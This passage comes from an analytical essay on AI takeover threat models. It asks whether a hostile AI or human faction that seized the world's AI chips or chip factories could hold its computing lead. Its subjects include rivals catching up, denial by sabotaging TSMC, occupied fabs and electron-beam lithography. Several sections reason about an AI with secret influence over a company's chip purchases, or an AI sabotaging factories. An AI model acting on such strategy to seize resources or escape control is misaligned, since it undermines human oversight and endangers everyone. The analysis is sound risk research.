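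*f* × 0.91^*t* ÷ [0.91^*t* + 1.04 × (2.5^*t* − 1)]

The model leaves out failures among the new chips. Including them would raise the holder's share by less than one percentage point in the first two years.

If the holder had seized every AI chip on Earth but no factories, its rivals would match its computing power after 8.4 months. Its share of the world's total would fall to 37% after a year and 13% after two. If it had seized half the chips, its share would be 18% after a year and 7% after two. An AI that seized only one leading developer's chips might start with 10% to 15% of the total, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Its share would be about 4% to 6% after a year and no more than 2% after two.

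| What happens to production | Chips seized | Rivals draw level | Holder's share after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | All | After 8.4 months | 37% | 13% |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year, and no chips fail | All | After 8.8 months | 39% | 15% |
| Stays at its starting rate | All | After 11.5 months | 49% | 30% |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | Half | Level from the start | 18% | 7% |
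| Stops completely | Half | Level throughout | 50% | 50% |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year, and the holder gets it all | Half | Never | 82% | 93% |

The result barely changes with a different starting point. If quarterly sales grew 2.5-fold a year from the 4 million of late 2025, the stock would be about 49 million at the end of 2026, and factories would add about 73 million in 2027, or 1.49 times the stock. If someone seized the whole stock then, their rivals would catch up after 8.7 months. Dean's forecast from April 2025 gives a ratio of 1.5, as does any steady growth of 2.5-fold a year once the stock is growing as fast as sales.

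These estimates also imply that the stock grew about 2.5- to 2.7-fold in 2026, a little less than in 2025. Someone who seized half the world's chips at the end of 2025 would then have nearly a fifth a year later, rather than the sixth they would have if the stock had tripled again.

Most of the 90% intervals for Epoch's sales figures span a factor of about two. The model uses only ratios, so an error that made every figure too high by the same proportion wouldn't affect it, but undercounting the newest chips would. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2.5 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, but Nvidia's chief executive had said 3 million. If the higher figure is right, production is larger relative to the stock than the model assumes, and rivals would catch up slightly sooner.

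Rivals would catch up much sooner in their capacity to run agents. If the chips made in 2027 were again 2.25 times as good at running agents per H100-equivalent, rivals would catch up in about four and a half months. After a year, someone who had seized every existing chip would have a fifth of the world's agent capacity.

### Which assumptions matter

The failure rate hardly matters as long as the rivals keep the factories. If 9% of chips failed each year, the rivals would draw level with a holder of every existing chip after 8.4 months. With no failures, the holder would stay ahead for less than two weeks longer. At 20% a year, the rate for badly cooled data centres with little maintenance, the rivals would draw level after 7.9 months. In the first eight months, the holder would lose about 6% of its chips at the 9% rate, while its rivals would buy almost as many chips as it started with.

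Slower growth would give the holder slightly more time. If production stopped growing on the day of the seizure, rivals would still match the holder in about a year, because by the end of 2026 factories would already be adding computing power equal to about 95% of the existing stock each year. If spending stayed flat but each dollar continued to buy 49% more computing power every year, they would need about ten months.

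But the holder would stay ahead much longer if growth had stopped well before the seizure. After two years of flat production, the world's stock would be about three times what the factories make in a year, and someone who then seized all of it would stay ahead for about 2.4 years. A seized stock loses its lead so quickly because the chip industry is growing rapidly. A slump in AI spending would therefore make old chips more valuable to seize.

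If nobody can make chips, the holder's share stays the same as long as both sides' chips fail at the same rate. A holder of half the chips would still have half after ten years, though both sides would have fewer. If one side maintains its chips better, its share grows. For example, if the holder lost 20% of its chips a year for lack of technicians while its rivals lost 4%, its share would fall from 50% to 29% in five years.

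A holder who receives the new chips can start with a much smaller share of the existing stock. In the table, someone with half the stock and all the new production has 93% of the world's computing power after two years. An AI with secret influence over one fast-growing company would benefit in the same way, but less, because if it controlled the company's purchases it could gain a larger share of computing power without taking anyone else's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

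### Stopping production instead of capturing it

Denial means keeping rivals from getting new chips without being able to make them oneself. If someone who had seized every AI chip also stopped the factories, rivals couldn't catch up until they restarted production. The holder would only have to keep one essential part of the supply chain from working, which would be much easier than capturing that part intact and wouldn't require knowing how to run a chip factory.

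Denial therefore protects the holder's share, as capturing the factories would, but it doesn't give the holder new chips, even to replace the ones that fail. It does give the holder time to develop its own chip industry or to defeat its rivals in some other way.

American export controls show that, even in peacetime, a country with plenty of money and engineers can fall far behind if it can't buy a few key products. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and together with its allies it also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, partly because Nvidia keeps growing.

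Some chips also get past export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* says this is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A human faction that controlled the United States would inherit these imperfect controls.

Blocking only part of chip production has a limited effect while production is growing quickly. Suppose the holder has seized every existing chip and halves production of new ones, but the remaining half still grows 2.5-fold a year. Its rivals then catch up after about 13 months instead of 8. If the holder blocks 90% of production, catching up takes them about 2.4 years. To protect its lead for longer than that, the holder has to block nearly all production, or at least stop it from growing.

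If production stayed at a tenth of its starting rate and both sides lost 9% of their chips a year, the rivals would take about seven years to draw level. If no chips failed, they would take more than ten. The more effectively the rivals are denied new chips, the more the physical lifetime of chips matters. Seized chips could therefore stay decisive for decades if the factories had been destroyed, but might not if TSMC were still supplying the rivals.

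An AI secretly working inside a large company would lose its own supply of new chips if it sabotaged TSMC's factories, and people would start looking for whoever was responsible. It would have little reason to do this until someone was about to expose it. An openly hostile AI that was already cut off from new chips would have much less to lose. How long it could keep the factories shut would depend on how well its rivals could defend and repair them during a conflict.

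### Whether better software could make up the difference

The side with fewer chips might still do more with them. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If one side's software needs half as much computing power as the other's for the same work, each of its chips can do twice as much work.

An actor that seized every chip and then received no new ones would need better software to keep up with its rivals. After a year it would have 0.91 units of computing power and its rivals would have 1.56, so its software would have to be 1.7 times as efficient as theirs, and the gap would widen quickly after that.

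| Time since the seizure | Advantage needed after seizing all chips | Advantage needed after seizing half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 times | 4.4 times |
| 2 years | 6.6 times | 14 times |
| 3 years | 20 times | 41 times |

Published estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, so the numbers above may not seem very demanding. The low estimates tend to come from comparing how much computing power different models needed in training to reach the same quality. The highest come from measuring how quickly developers can match a frontier model's abilities with a much smaller model, which is easier than reaching those abilities for the first time.

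Prices have fallen even faster in some cases. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. But cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also reduce prices, so these figures don't measure software progress alone.

Software progress would help the holder only if its rivals didn't share it. If both sides' software became ten times as efficient, the ratio of their effective computing power would stay the same. The general rate of progress matters only because it determines how much a software lead of a few months would help.

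Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, give a rough idea of how long such leads last today. The best one on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that it scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in computing power, and hacking is only one skill.

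Suppose a holder of every chip has software that stays six and a half months ahead of its rivals'. If software becomes 3 times as efficient each year, the lead gives the holder 1.8 times as much effective compute per chip, and the rivals catch up in total effective compute after about 12 months, instead of 8 without the lead. If software becomes 60 times as efficient each year, the holder gets 9 times as much per chip, and the rivals need about 27 months. The rate of software progress therefore matters far more than the failure rate of the chips. But even at the faster rate, a constant lead only delays the rivals, and the holder would need a lead that kept growing to stay ahead indefinitely.

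For the first few months, someone who seized every AI chip might well extend their advantage, because they could run experiments that nobody else could. AI research needs a lot of computing power, and OpenAI used about half of its own for research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But rivals would still have most of the world's researchers, and probably saved copies of many models. Over time, they would also need fewer chips to run a good model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that smaller, cheaper models "will quickly match today's frontier".

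A holder that kept only half the chips would have a much weaker research advantage. Its rivals would start with as many chips as it had and would soon have several times as many. After a year, the holder would need software 4.4 times as efficient as theirs, despite running fewer experiments. This seems possible only if the holder's research AI were much better than any AI its rivals could use.

AI systems that could greatly speed up AI research would make that more plausible. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That suggests the researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much the agents speed up their research. Use could also rise because researchers give the agents less valuable work. In November, Epoch AI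 tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Epoch's work is mostly data analysis and writing, so an AI could fail Epoch's test and still be very good at making other AIs more efficient. But the results give little support to the idea that a system available at the end of 2026 could, by itself, gain several-fold on the world's other researchers every year. A holder that seized chips a few years later might have such a system. If its rivals had one too, their extra chips would help them use it.

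### What the model leaves out

The model counts chips when they are sold. Installing them takes time, though less than it used to. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to bring new hardware into service in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. If the rivals' first new chips took three months to start working, the rivals would need about 11 months to match a group that held every existing chip. With a six-month delay, they would need about 14.

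Finding enough electricity could take longer. Dean forecasts that AI data centres will use 29 gigawatts in 2026 and 62 in 2027, so the industry already has to add 33 gigawatts in one year. A holder that had physically captured every AI data centre would also have the power connections, cooling and buildings that the rivals needed for their new chips. The rivals would need about 27 gigawatts at new sites to match the holder's computing power, if the new chips were as efficient as Dean expects. But if the rivals still controlled the power stations, they could cut off the seized data centres and send the electricity to their own.

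A hijacker working over the internet would leave its rivals in a better position, because the owners could replace the seized machines. Even if they had to leave the old chips in place for a while, they would still have the half-finished data centres they had been preparing for the next deliveries.

The seizure might also disrupt the rivals' ability to pay for chips. The companies that buy most of them would have lost the machines they use to earn income, and some would probably cancel their orders. Governments could take over the orders, as they do with weapons in wartime. They might even increase production by switching factory capacity from phone and computer processors to AI chips. Dean estimates that AI chips would use no more than about 40% of TSMC's most advanced production lines by 2027. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory would still limit how much governments could increase production.

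A holder also does not have to keep its lead forever. If a few months of computing were enough to design a decisive weapon or find a way into the rivals' networks, the holder could finish before its lead disappeared. A holder of every chip would have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. At peak speed, they could do 10^30 operations, Karnofsky's figure for training the first human-level AI, in about four months. The rivals would need eight months to match the holder's computing power, and about 15 months to match the total computing it had done since the seizure.

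Physical work would be harder to finish in time. The holder might design a weapon in a month but need a year to build and test it. By then its rivals would have nearly twice as much computing power as the holder, and they might have used theirs to discover what it was building.

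## Whether chip factories can be seized and kept running

Someone who seized every AI chip in the world would lose the lead in less than a year if rivals kept the factories. Seizing the factories too would help only if they could be kept running, and a fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) is much harder to keep running than a data centre. A data centre can keep computing for a while with only electricity and cooling, whereas a fab uses up chemicals, gases and spare parts from several countries, and its machines need constant adjustment by people who know them well.

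### From design to server

An accelerator begins as a set of computer files that engineers at a company such as Nvidia spend years designing. A thief could copy the files quickly, but they are useless without a fab that can make chips from them.

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines cover it with a thin film and a light-sensitive coating, project a pattern onto the coating, and etch the pattern into the film. They repeat this for dozens of layers, in more than a thousand steps, until each chip on the wafer has billions of transistors and the wires that join them.

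ASML's EUV machines print the finest layers of a chip. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, see no current alternative to them for chips of the 5-nanometre generation and later, which include the most advanced accelerators. The machines work to tolerances often smaller than an atom, so slight vibration or contamination can spoil the chips.

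Meanwhile, a memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory by stacking 8 or 12 thin memory chips. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and several of these stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. After testing, another company puts the finished accelerators on circuit boards and builds them into servers.

The times in the table are rough industry figures, since chipmakers rarely publish exact ones.

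| Step | Main firms and places | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, and Google with Broadcom (United States) | Years, once for each design |
| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan), which together make about half | Fabs keep some in stock |
| Processing in the fab | TSMC (mostly Taiwan), with Samsung and Intel behind it | Three to five months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States, with plants in Asia) | Months, alongside the processor |
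| Packaging and testing | TSMC, with some work at ASE, Amkor and Intel | About six weeks |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and other mostly Taiwanese firms | Weeks |

A blank wafer therefore takes five to seven months to become part of a working server, and a huge number of unfinished chips are in production at any moment. At the growth rates in the last section's model, companies would sell accelerators equivalent to about 14 million H100s in the first three months of 2027. Most of those would already be in a factory at the end of 2026. Someone who seized the factories then and kept the workers could try to finish the chips.

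### Shortages at TSMC and the memory makers

The main families of AI chips are all moving to the same TSMC process, the 3-nanometre N3. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) list Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X among its users. They expect AI to take just under 60% of N3 production in 2026 and 86% in 2027. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* said of TSMC that "every leading AI chip still runs through its factories".

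TSMC can't make enough chips to meet demand. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said early in 2026 that customers had told him "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (Stratechery, *TSMC Risk*). In June he told reporters that demand exceeded what the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*), and in October he said the gap was still large (聯合新聞網, *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產*).

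More money won't close the gap quickly. TSMC has no spare cleanroom space for more N3 machines, and Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build. He expected TSMC's planned 2026 investment, then $52 billion to $56 billion, to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that by October TSMC had raised the plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion and had nearly 25 construction projects under way. One of them, another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, should start volume production in the first half of 2028.

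Memory is just as scarce. Samsung has already allocated all of its 2027 output of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, according to a press release quoted in TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'*. Memory companies benefit when investors believe such forecasts, but their customers seem to believe them too, since they have signed long-term contracts for 60% to 70% of Samsung's capacity.

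Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make about 90% of the world's DRAM, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. DRAM is the ordinary working memory on which high-bandwidth memory is based. A group that captured TSMC but lost the South Korean factories would soon run out of memory for its processors.

Someone with authority over the whole supply chain could make more accelerators by making fewer phone chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7, though these would also need memory and packaging. But nobody has a spare fab to replace one lost in a conflict, at least until new ones open from 2028 onward.

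### What the Arizona plants can do without Taiwan

TSMC's first fab in Arizona makes 4-nanometre chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell, and TSMC says its yield (the share of chips that work) matches Taiwan's. The consultant Handel Jones estimates that the fab processes 30,000 wafers a month, or 10% to 12% of TSMC's worldwide supply. In Taiwan, TSMC processes 250,000 to 300,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines alone. These figures come from 世界新聞網's *川普親赴台積電動土典禮 紐時揭為何美企仍難擺脫對台灣依賴*, which is based on a New York Times report from December 2026.

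A tenth of TSMC's supply could make a lot of AI chips. A wafer carries a little over 60 Blackwell processors, and each Blackwell accelerator joins two of them. If Arizona made only these processors and two-thirds of them worked, it could supply about 600,000 accelerators a month. Each accelerator is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a year's output would be roughly 17 million H100-equivalents, half the world total assumed for 2026 in the last section's model. This is an emergency maximum, not a forecast, because Apple, AMD and the fab's other customers would have to give up their production capacity.

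For now, though, every chip made in Arizona has to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC is building packaging plants in Phoenix and working with outside firms, which should partly solve this in the next few years. Nvidia has already used Amkor to package H200s for China, and Google and Amazon use Intel's packaging method for some of their chips, according to Chiam and colleagues. Moving a product to another packaging company takes time, but it is probably much easier than building a fab.

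Arizona's fabs also lag in technology. The second should begin making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, when TSMC expects to start making 1.6-nanometre chips in Taiwan. Taiwanese law requires the company's foreign fabs to stay at least one generation behind, partly to preserve other countries' interest in defending the island. So a human faction that took over the United States at the end of 2026 could make Blackwell processors there, but not Rubin ones. It would still need South Korean memory, because Micron, the American supplier, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Chiam and colleagues also think Micron is behind its competitors in HBM4.

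### The claim that force would stop the factories

"Nobody can control TSMC by force," Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, told CNN in 2022. According to DatacenterDynamics, he said a TSMC factory depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and the software engineers use to diagnose faults. An invasion, he argued, would break that connection and stop the factories, even if TSMC's staff worked for the invader.

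Liu knew the factories well, and the list of foreign suppliers supports his claim. But he had a reason to make his company sound impossible to capture. He spoke as China was preparing military drills over an American politician's visit to Taiwan, and he said he wanted people to "think twice" about a war. He didn't say how long a factory could keep running on the parts and chemicals it already had. Some materials could run out within days, while others could last many months.

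His argument also assumes that foreign suppliers would stop helping. They probably would after a Chinese invasion, but they might not after a quiet takeover in which TSMC kept its management and an AI controlled the company's largest customers, since the suppliers would notice nothing wrong.

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The article, which TechCentral republished, relies entirely on unnamed sources. Two of them said that when the Dutch government raised the threat with ASML, the company reassured officials that it could shut the machines down remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The sources also said that EUV machines need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, though the article gives no timeframe.

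The claim has become somewhat more plausible since then, but nobody has confirmed it publicly. In 2026, the American government suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML responded with a document for officials in Washington, which Jacobs describes in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. ASML listed 314 EUV machines in use and 26 retired ones, none of them in China, and said it could automatically detect any "loss of connectivity". The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* adds that ASML's own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs.

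ASML has publicly described a system for monitoring its machines, but not one for switching them off. A company that services machines online could probably add a remote shutoff, and the 2024 sources may have described it correctly. But a remote command needs a working connection, and neither company has explained what would happen to a machine that had lost it. The need for spare parts is a better reason to expect an occupier to fail eventually, because it doesn't depend on anyone sending a command in time.

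### Knowledge that is not written down

An occupier with every machine and spare part would still need to know how to use them. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that experienced workers have it but haven't written it down. This is why, in Timothy B. Lee's thought experiment, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs if all their workers vanished. He tells Asterisk that thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

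Ajeya Cotra replies that by the time this matters, companies will have trained AI systems on the Taiwanese worker's job, because automating it will be profitable. She also replies that AI systems may become so good at learning that they can work out an unfamiliar job from textbooks and experiments, doing it badly at first and then improving.

Lee partly accepts the first reply, but he suspects that fabs have already automated most of their routine work. The remaining workers repair machines when something unusual goes wrong, and the knowledge these repairs require is the hardest to write down or teach to an AI. Clara Collier, the interviewer, adds that companies have less reason to train an AI on the work of obscure suppliers further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those jobs, much as language models learned many office tasks without separate training for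 each.

Her first reply seems strong for TSMC, where a small improvement in yield is worth a lot of money, and weaker for a small company that makes one valve for one machine. It also depends on timing, since chip companies are only beginning to give repair work to robots, and an AI that took over at the end of 2026 could hardly rely on it.

The second reply faces a practical limit, because experiments in a fab are slow. If a wafer takes three months to process and the AI needs ten complete attempts, each building on the last, the work takes two and a half years. The AI could save time by testing a few steps at a time, measuring wafers between steps, and trying many variations in parallel. Better reasoning would also reduce the number of attempts, but it wouldn't make each wafer go through the machines much faster.

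Lee's example may overstate how much knowledge would be lost with the workers, though. Fabs store machine settings, sensor readings and repair records in their computers, and an AI that took over an undamaged fab could read all of this data, going back years. "Decades" therefore seems too pessimistic for a very capable AI. "Months" seems too optimistic, because the data wouldn't cover everything, such as how a worn part feels or which supplier's seals tend to leak.

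People also take their knowledge with them when they move. Gilli and colleagues mention press reports that former ASML engineers helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype EUV machine by taking apart and studying older machines. The prototype is far from ready for continuous use in a factory. According to Gilli and colleagues, having ASML's equipment doesn't give its owner ASML's supplier relationships, maintenance ability or experience in making the parts work together. Still, an occupier who kept even a few hundred of the right people would be far better off than the survivors in Lee's thought experiment.

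### Chinese fabs under restrictions

China has more experience than any other country in making advanced chips with limited foreign help. It can't buy EUV machines, so it uses ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which need several exposures to print the finest patterns. According to one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Chinese fabs had at least 340 DUV machines in late 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses some of them to make Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processors.

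SMIC can make chips this way, but industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of them are usable, compared with the usual 80%. Each wafer also takes more machine time. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

However, ASML still services most of its machines in China, so China's experience doesn't show whether a country could run fabs without outside help. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines (the most precise kind) to China and, in the Senate's version, end their servicing. In early December 2026, Congress was still deciding whether to add the Act to the annual defence bill. The Dutch government has rejected the Act.

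Predictions about a service ban differ widely. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) claims that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source for the figure. In *Lithography War* (2026), the pseudonymous lithography veteran @lithos_graphein writes that governments and the press have ignored what would happen to about 350 machines if ASML left. The writer expects the machines to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle some machines and study their data.

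If that is right, China would lose ASML under a ban but keep many of the people who repair the machines. It could also take parts from some machines to keep others running, as a holder of seized chips could do with servers. An occupier of TSMC might manage something similar if the local service engineers cooperated, but EUV machines are more complicated than DUV machines, and there are far fewer of them to take parts from. A reasonable guess is therefore that an isolated fab that kept its workers could sustain useful production for about a year, though nobody has tested this.

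### Recovery from accidents, and the move to Arizona

Fabs recover quickly from most accidents when their staff and suppliers are available. TSMC said that more than 70% of its machines were running again within ten hours of the major earthquake off Taiwan's east coast in April 2024. Power cuts can do more harm. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut stopped a large memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Western Digital, which shared the plant, expected the return to normal to take about a month. A winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, and the fab took around six weeks to recover.

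These recoveries suggest that a fab can recover from some interruptions. If a takeover cut the power for a day or scared the workers away for a week, the holder might lose a month or two of production. But in each of these cases, the owners could call in the machines' makers and order replacements for whatever had broken. Taiwan also imports nearly all of its fuel, so an occupier who couldn't bring ships in would eventually face an indefinite power cut.

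TSMC's Arizona site gives an idea of how long it takes to reproduce the company's methods elsewhere when everyone involved cooperates. TSMC announced the site in May 2020 and received the first chipmaking equipment in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* reports that the first fab began volume production in late 2024. That was more than four years after the announcement and about two years after the equipment arrived.

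The second fab should start up much faster. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that its equipment is due to be moved in during the last quarter of 2026, and TSMC plans volume production by the third quarter of 2027. If TSMC meets this schedule, the time between moving in equipment and volume production will fall from about two years at the first fab to less than one. Much of the first fab's delay probably came from training workers, finding local suppliers and getting permits, and TSMC doesn't have to repeat all of that work.

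An occupier that took over a working fab would not have to build it or install the equipment. But if it had lost the staff, it would need to train replacements without TSMC's help, which would probably take at least two years. Skilled workers from Samsung or Intel would need less time than people or AIs that had never worked in a fab.

### Owning, occupying and having cooperation

Legal ownership of a fab gives its holder very little by itself, because making chips depends on getting workers and suppliers to do their jobs. Nvidia gets more AI chips from TSMC than anyone else without owning a fab. Elon Musk's companies will own Terafab, but TSMC, which is discussing whether to use some of Terafab's capacity, insists that it would have to run any such plant itself.

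The table compares what different kinds of control would produce. The durations are guesses based on the Chinese, Arizonan and accident evidence.

| What the holder has | Chips it could get | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over a big customer of TSMC | That customer's share of normal production | Until someone discovers the influence and stops the orders |
| Control of TSMC's management, with workers and suppliers cooperating | Normal production | As long as they cooperate |
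| The buildings and workers, but no foreign suppliers | Falling production, starting with unfinished wafers | Months, or perhaps a year or more with large stocks of parts |
| The buildings alone | Almost none at first | Nothing until the holder learns to run them, probably for years |

Even a short period of production could be very valuable. In the last section's model, an occupier who achieved only a quarter of normal production in 2027 would get about 21 million H100-equivalents, or two-fifths of all the AI computing power that existed at the start of that year. That is enough to change who has the most computing power, even if the factories then stopped permanently.

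But the occupier would need memory and packaging as well as processors. TSMC packages chips in Taiwan, so an occupier could have both the processors and the packaging, at least at first. SK Hynix and Samsung, which make high-bandwidth memory in South Korea, could stop deliveries on the day of an invasion. This memory is so scarce that TSMC is unlikely to have a year's supply in stock. The occupier might run out of memory before the EUV machines broke down.

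The quiet forms of control in the table's first two rows avoid this problem. A faction that openly took over the United States would fall between quiet control and occupation. It would have Arizona's fabs and the American toolmakers, and it might use persuasion or threats to keep Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands trading with it. If they refused, it would have one fab at the 4-nanometre level, a limited stock of foreign parts and too little memory.

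### How much less denial requires

The more steps the supply chain has, the easier denial becomes compared with capture. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of keeping each of ten essential steps running. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only an 11% chance of keeping all ten running, and an 89% chance that at least one will stop. Real steps aren't independent, and stockpiles can cover a short gap, but denial would still be much easier than capture with more realistic numbers.

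Stratechery argues that Chinese missiles could easily destroy TSMC's factories without an invasion, and that doing so would become China's best strategy if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage. DatacenterDynamics reports that American military academics have suggested that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own factories to deter an invasion.

Rebuilding would take years. Wei's figure of two to three years for a new fab assumes that customers, builders and toolmakers are all working normally. ASML would also have to supply new EUV machines. It had shipped a little over 200 by May 2024 and had made 340 by mid-2026, which suggests a rate of about 65 machines a year. If a war destroyed half of the 314 in use, ASML would need about two and a half years to replace them, provided its own factory and suppliers survived.

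Partial denial would still matter, but it would leave more chip production intact than TSMC's market share suggests. If Taiwan's fabs stopped and a government used all the wafers from TSMC's Arizona fabs for AI chips, the world could still have enough processors for several million accelerators a year. Samsung and Intel could make some more once the chips were redesigned for their processes. Packaging would then limit production for a while, and memory probably for longer.

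Opponents of the takeover, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States, could also withhold parts, materials and memory if an AI or its allies occupied TSMC. This might be their best response, since it requires no attack and would work even if the remote shut-off doesn't exist. They would lose most of their own new chips too, and both sides would have to fight with roughly the chips they already had.

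## Whether chips could be made without the present supply chain

If a war had wrecked the chip factories, or nobody were left to run them, whoever held the seized chips would have to build a new chip industry before those chips stopped working. Whether the holder could do this in time matters mainly if it has no serious rivals. Opponents who still had TSMC would overtake it within months, and nobody expects a new chip industry that soon.

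### Slow machines in vast numbers

Steven Byrnes, who imagined an AI starting again from one solar-powered chip, thinks it could build a chip industry far simpler than today's, because companies have organised the present supply chain to be cheap rather than simple. An AI with no competitors could use methods that would bankrupt a chipmaker. His example is electron-beam lithography, which he says can draw finer patterns than EUV and uses machines that are vastly easier to build. It is also extremely slow, so he imagines millions of machines in warehouses covering square kilometres.

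An electron-beam machine draws a pattern on a wafer much like a pen. In a vacuum, it moves a focused beam of electrons across the wafer, switching the beam on and off. The wafer is coated with resist, a film that becomes easier or harder to dissolve where electrons hit it. A chemical bath then washes away the more soluble parts. An EUV scanner is much faster because it copies a large area of the pattern at once from a master called a mask.

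The time *T* that a beam needs for one layer depends on the dose *D* (the electric charge the resist needs per square centimetre), the area *A* and the beam's current *I*:

*T* = *D* × *A* ÷ *I*

Finer patterns need a larger dose of electrons. Electrons land at random, so when each feature receives only a small number, some get too many and others too few. To keep this variation within tight limits, features 28 nanometres across need about 260 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Features 14 nanometres across, close to the finest that a standard EUV scanner prints, need about 1,040.

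A 30-centimetre wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres. If the pattern covers half of it and the beam carries 10 nanoamperes, a plausible current for fine work, drawing one layer of 14-nanometre features takes about 14 months. The journalist Paul van Gerven reports that ASML's NXE:3800E scanner processes more than 220 wafers an hour. Matching one scanner would take about 2.2 million such beams, so Byrnes's "millions" is about right.

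Machines with many beams are much faster. The Dutch company Mapper built one with 65,000 beams, designed to write a wafer an hour at the 28-nanometre generation. Mapper reported reaching half that speed, but one of its published tests was much easier, with 60-nanometre lines on only about 4% of a wafer. The company went bankrupt in 2018. Multibeam, a Californian company, says each writing chamber of its machines typically processes one to two wafers an hour. LaPedus reports in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* that the company's newest model has about 18 miniature columns with one beam each and can draw features of 30 nanometres or slightly less. Multibeam sells it for packaging and other specialised work, not for the most advanced processors.

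| Machine | Type of pattern | Wafers per hour | Machines to match one EUV scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beam of 10 nanoamperes (calculated) | Dense, 14 nm | 0.0001 | 2.2 million |
| Fast single-beam machine for making moulds | Mostly coarse | 0.1 | 2,100 |
| Mapper's 65,000-beam machine | 28 nm generation | 0.5 to 1 | 220 to 440 |
| Multibeam, each chamber | 30 nm and coarser | 1 to 2 | 110 to 220 |
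| ASML's NXE:3800E | About 13 nm | 220 | 1 |

The lower rows make electron beams look better than they are, because they compare coarse electron-beam patterns with fine scanner patterns. At 14 nanometres, Mapper's machine would need four times the dose and take at least four times as long, so matching one scanner would require 900 or more machines. Its beams were also too wide for patterns that fine.

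Byrnes's claim about resolution also needs a qualification. Electron beams can draw single lines 2 nanometres wide, but chips need dense patterns, and electrons scatter sideways in the resist and expose the gaps between lines. With most resists, it is hard to make both the lines and the gaps narrower than 20 or 25 nanometres. Each layer also has to line up with the one beneath it. Mapper's prototype had an alignment error of about 25 nanometres, while van Gerven gives 0.9 nanometres for the NXE:3800E.

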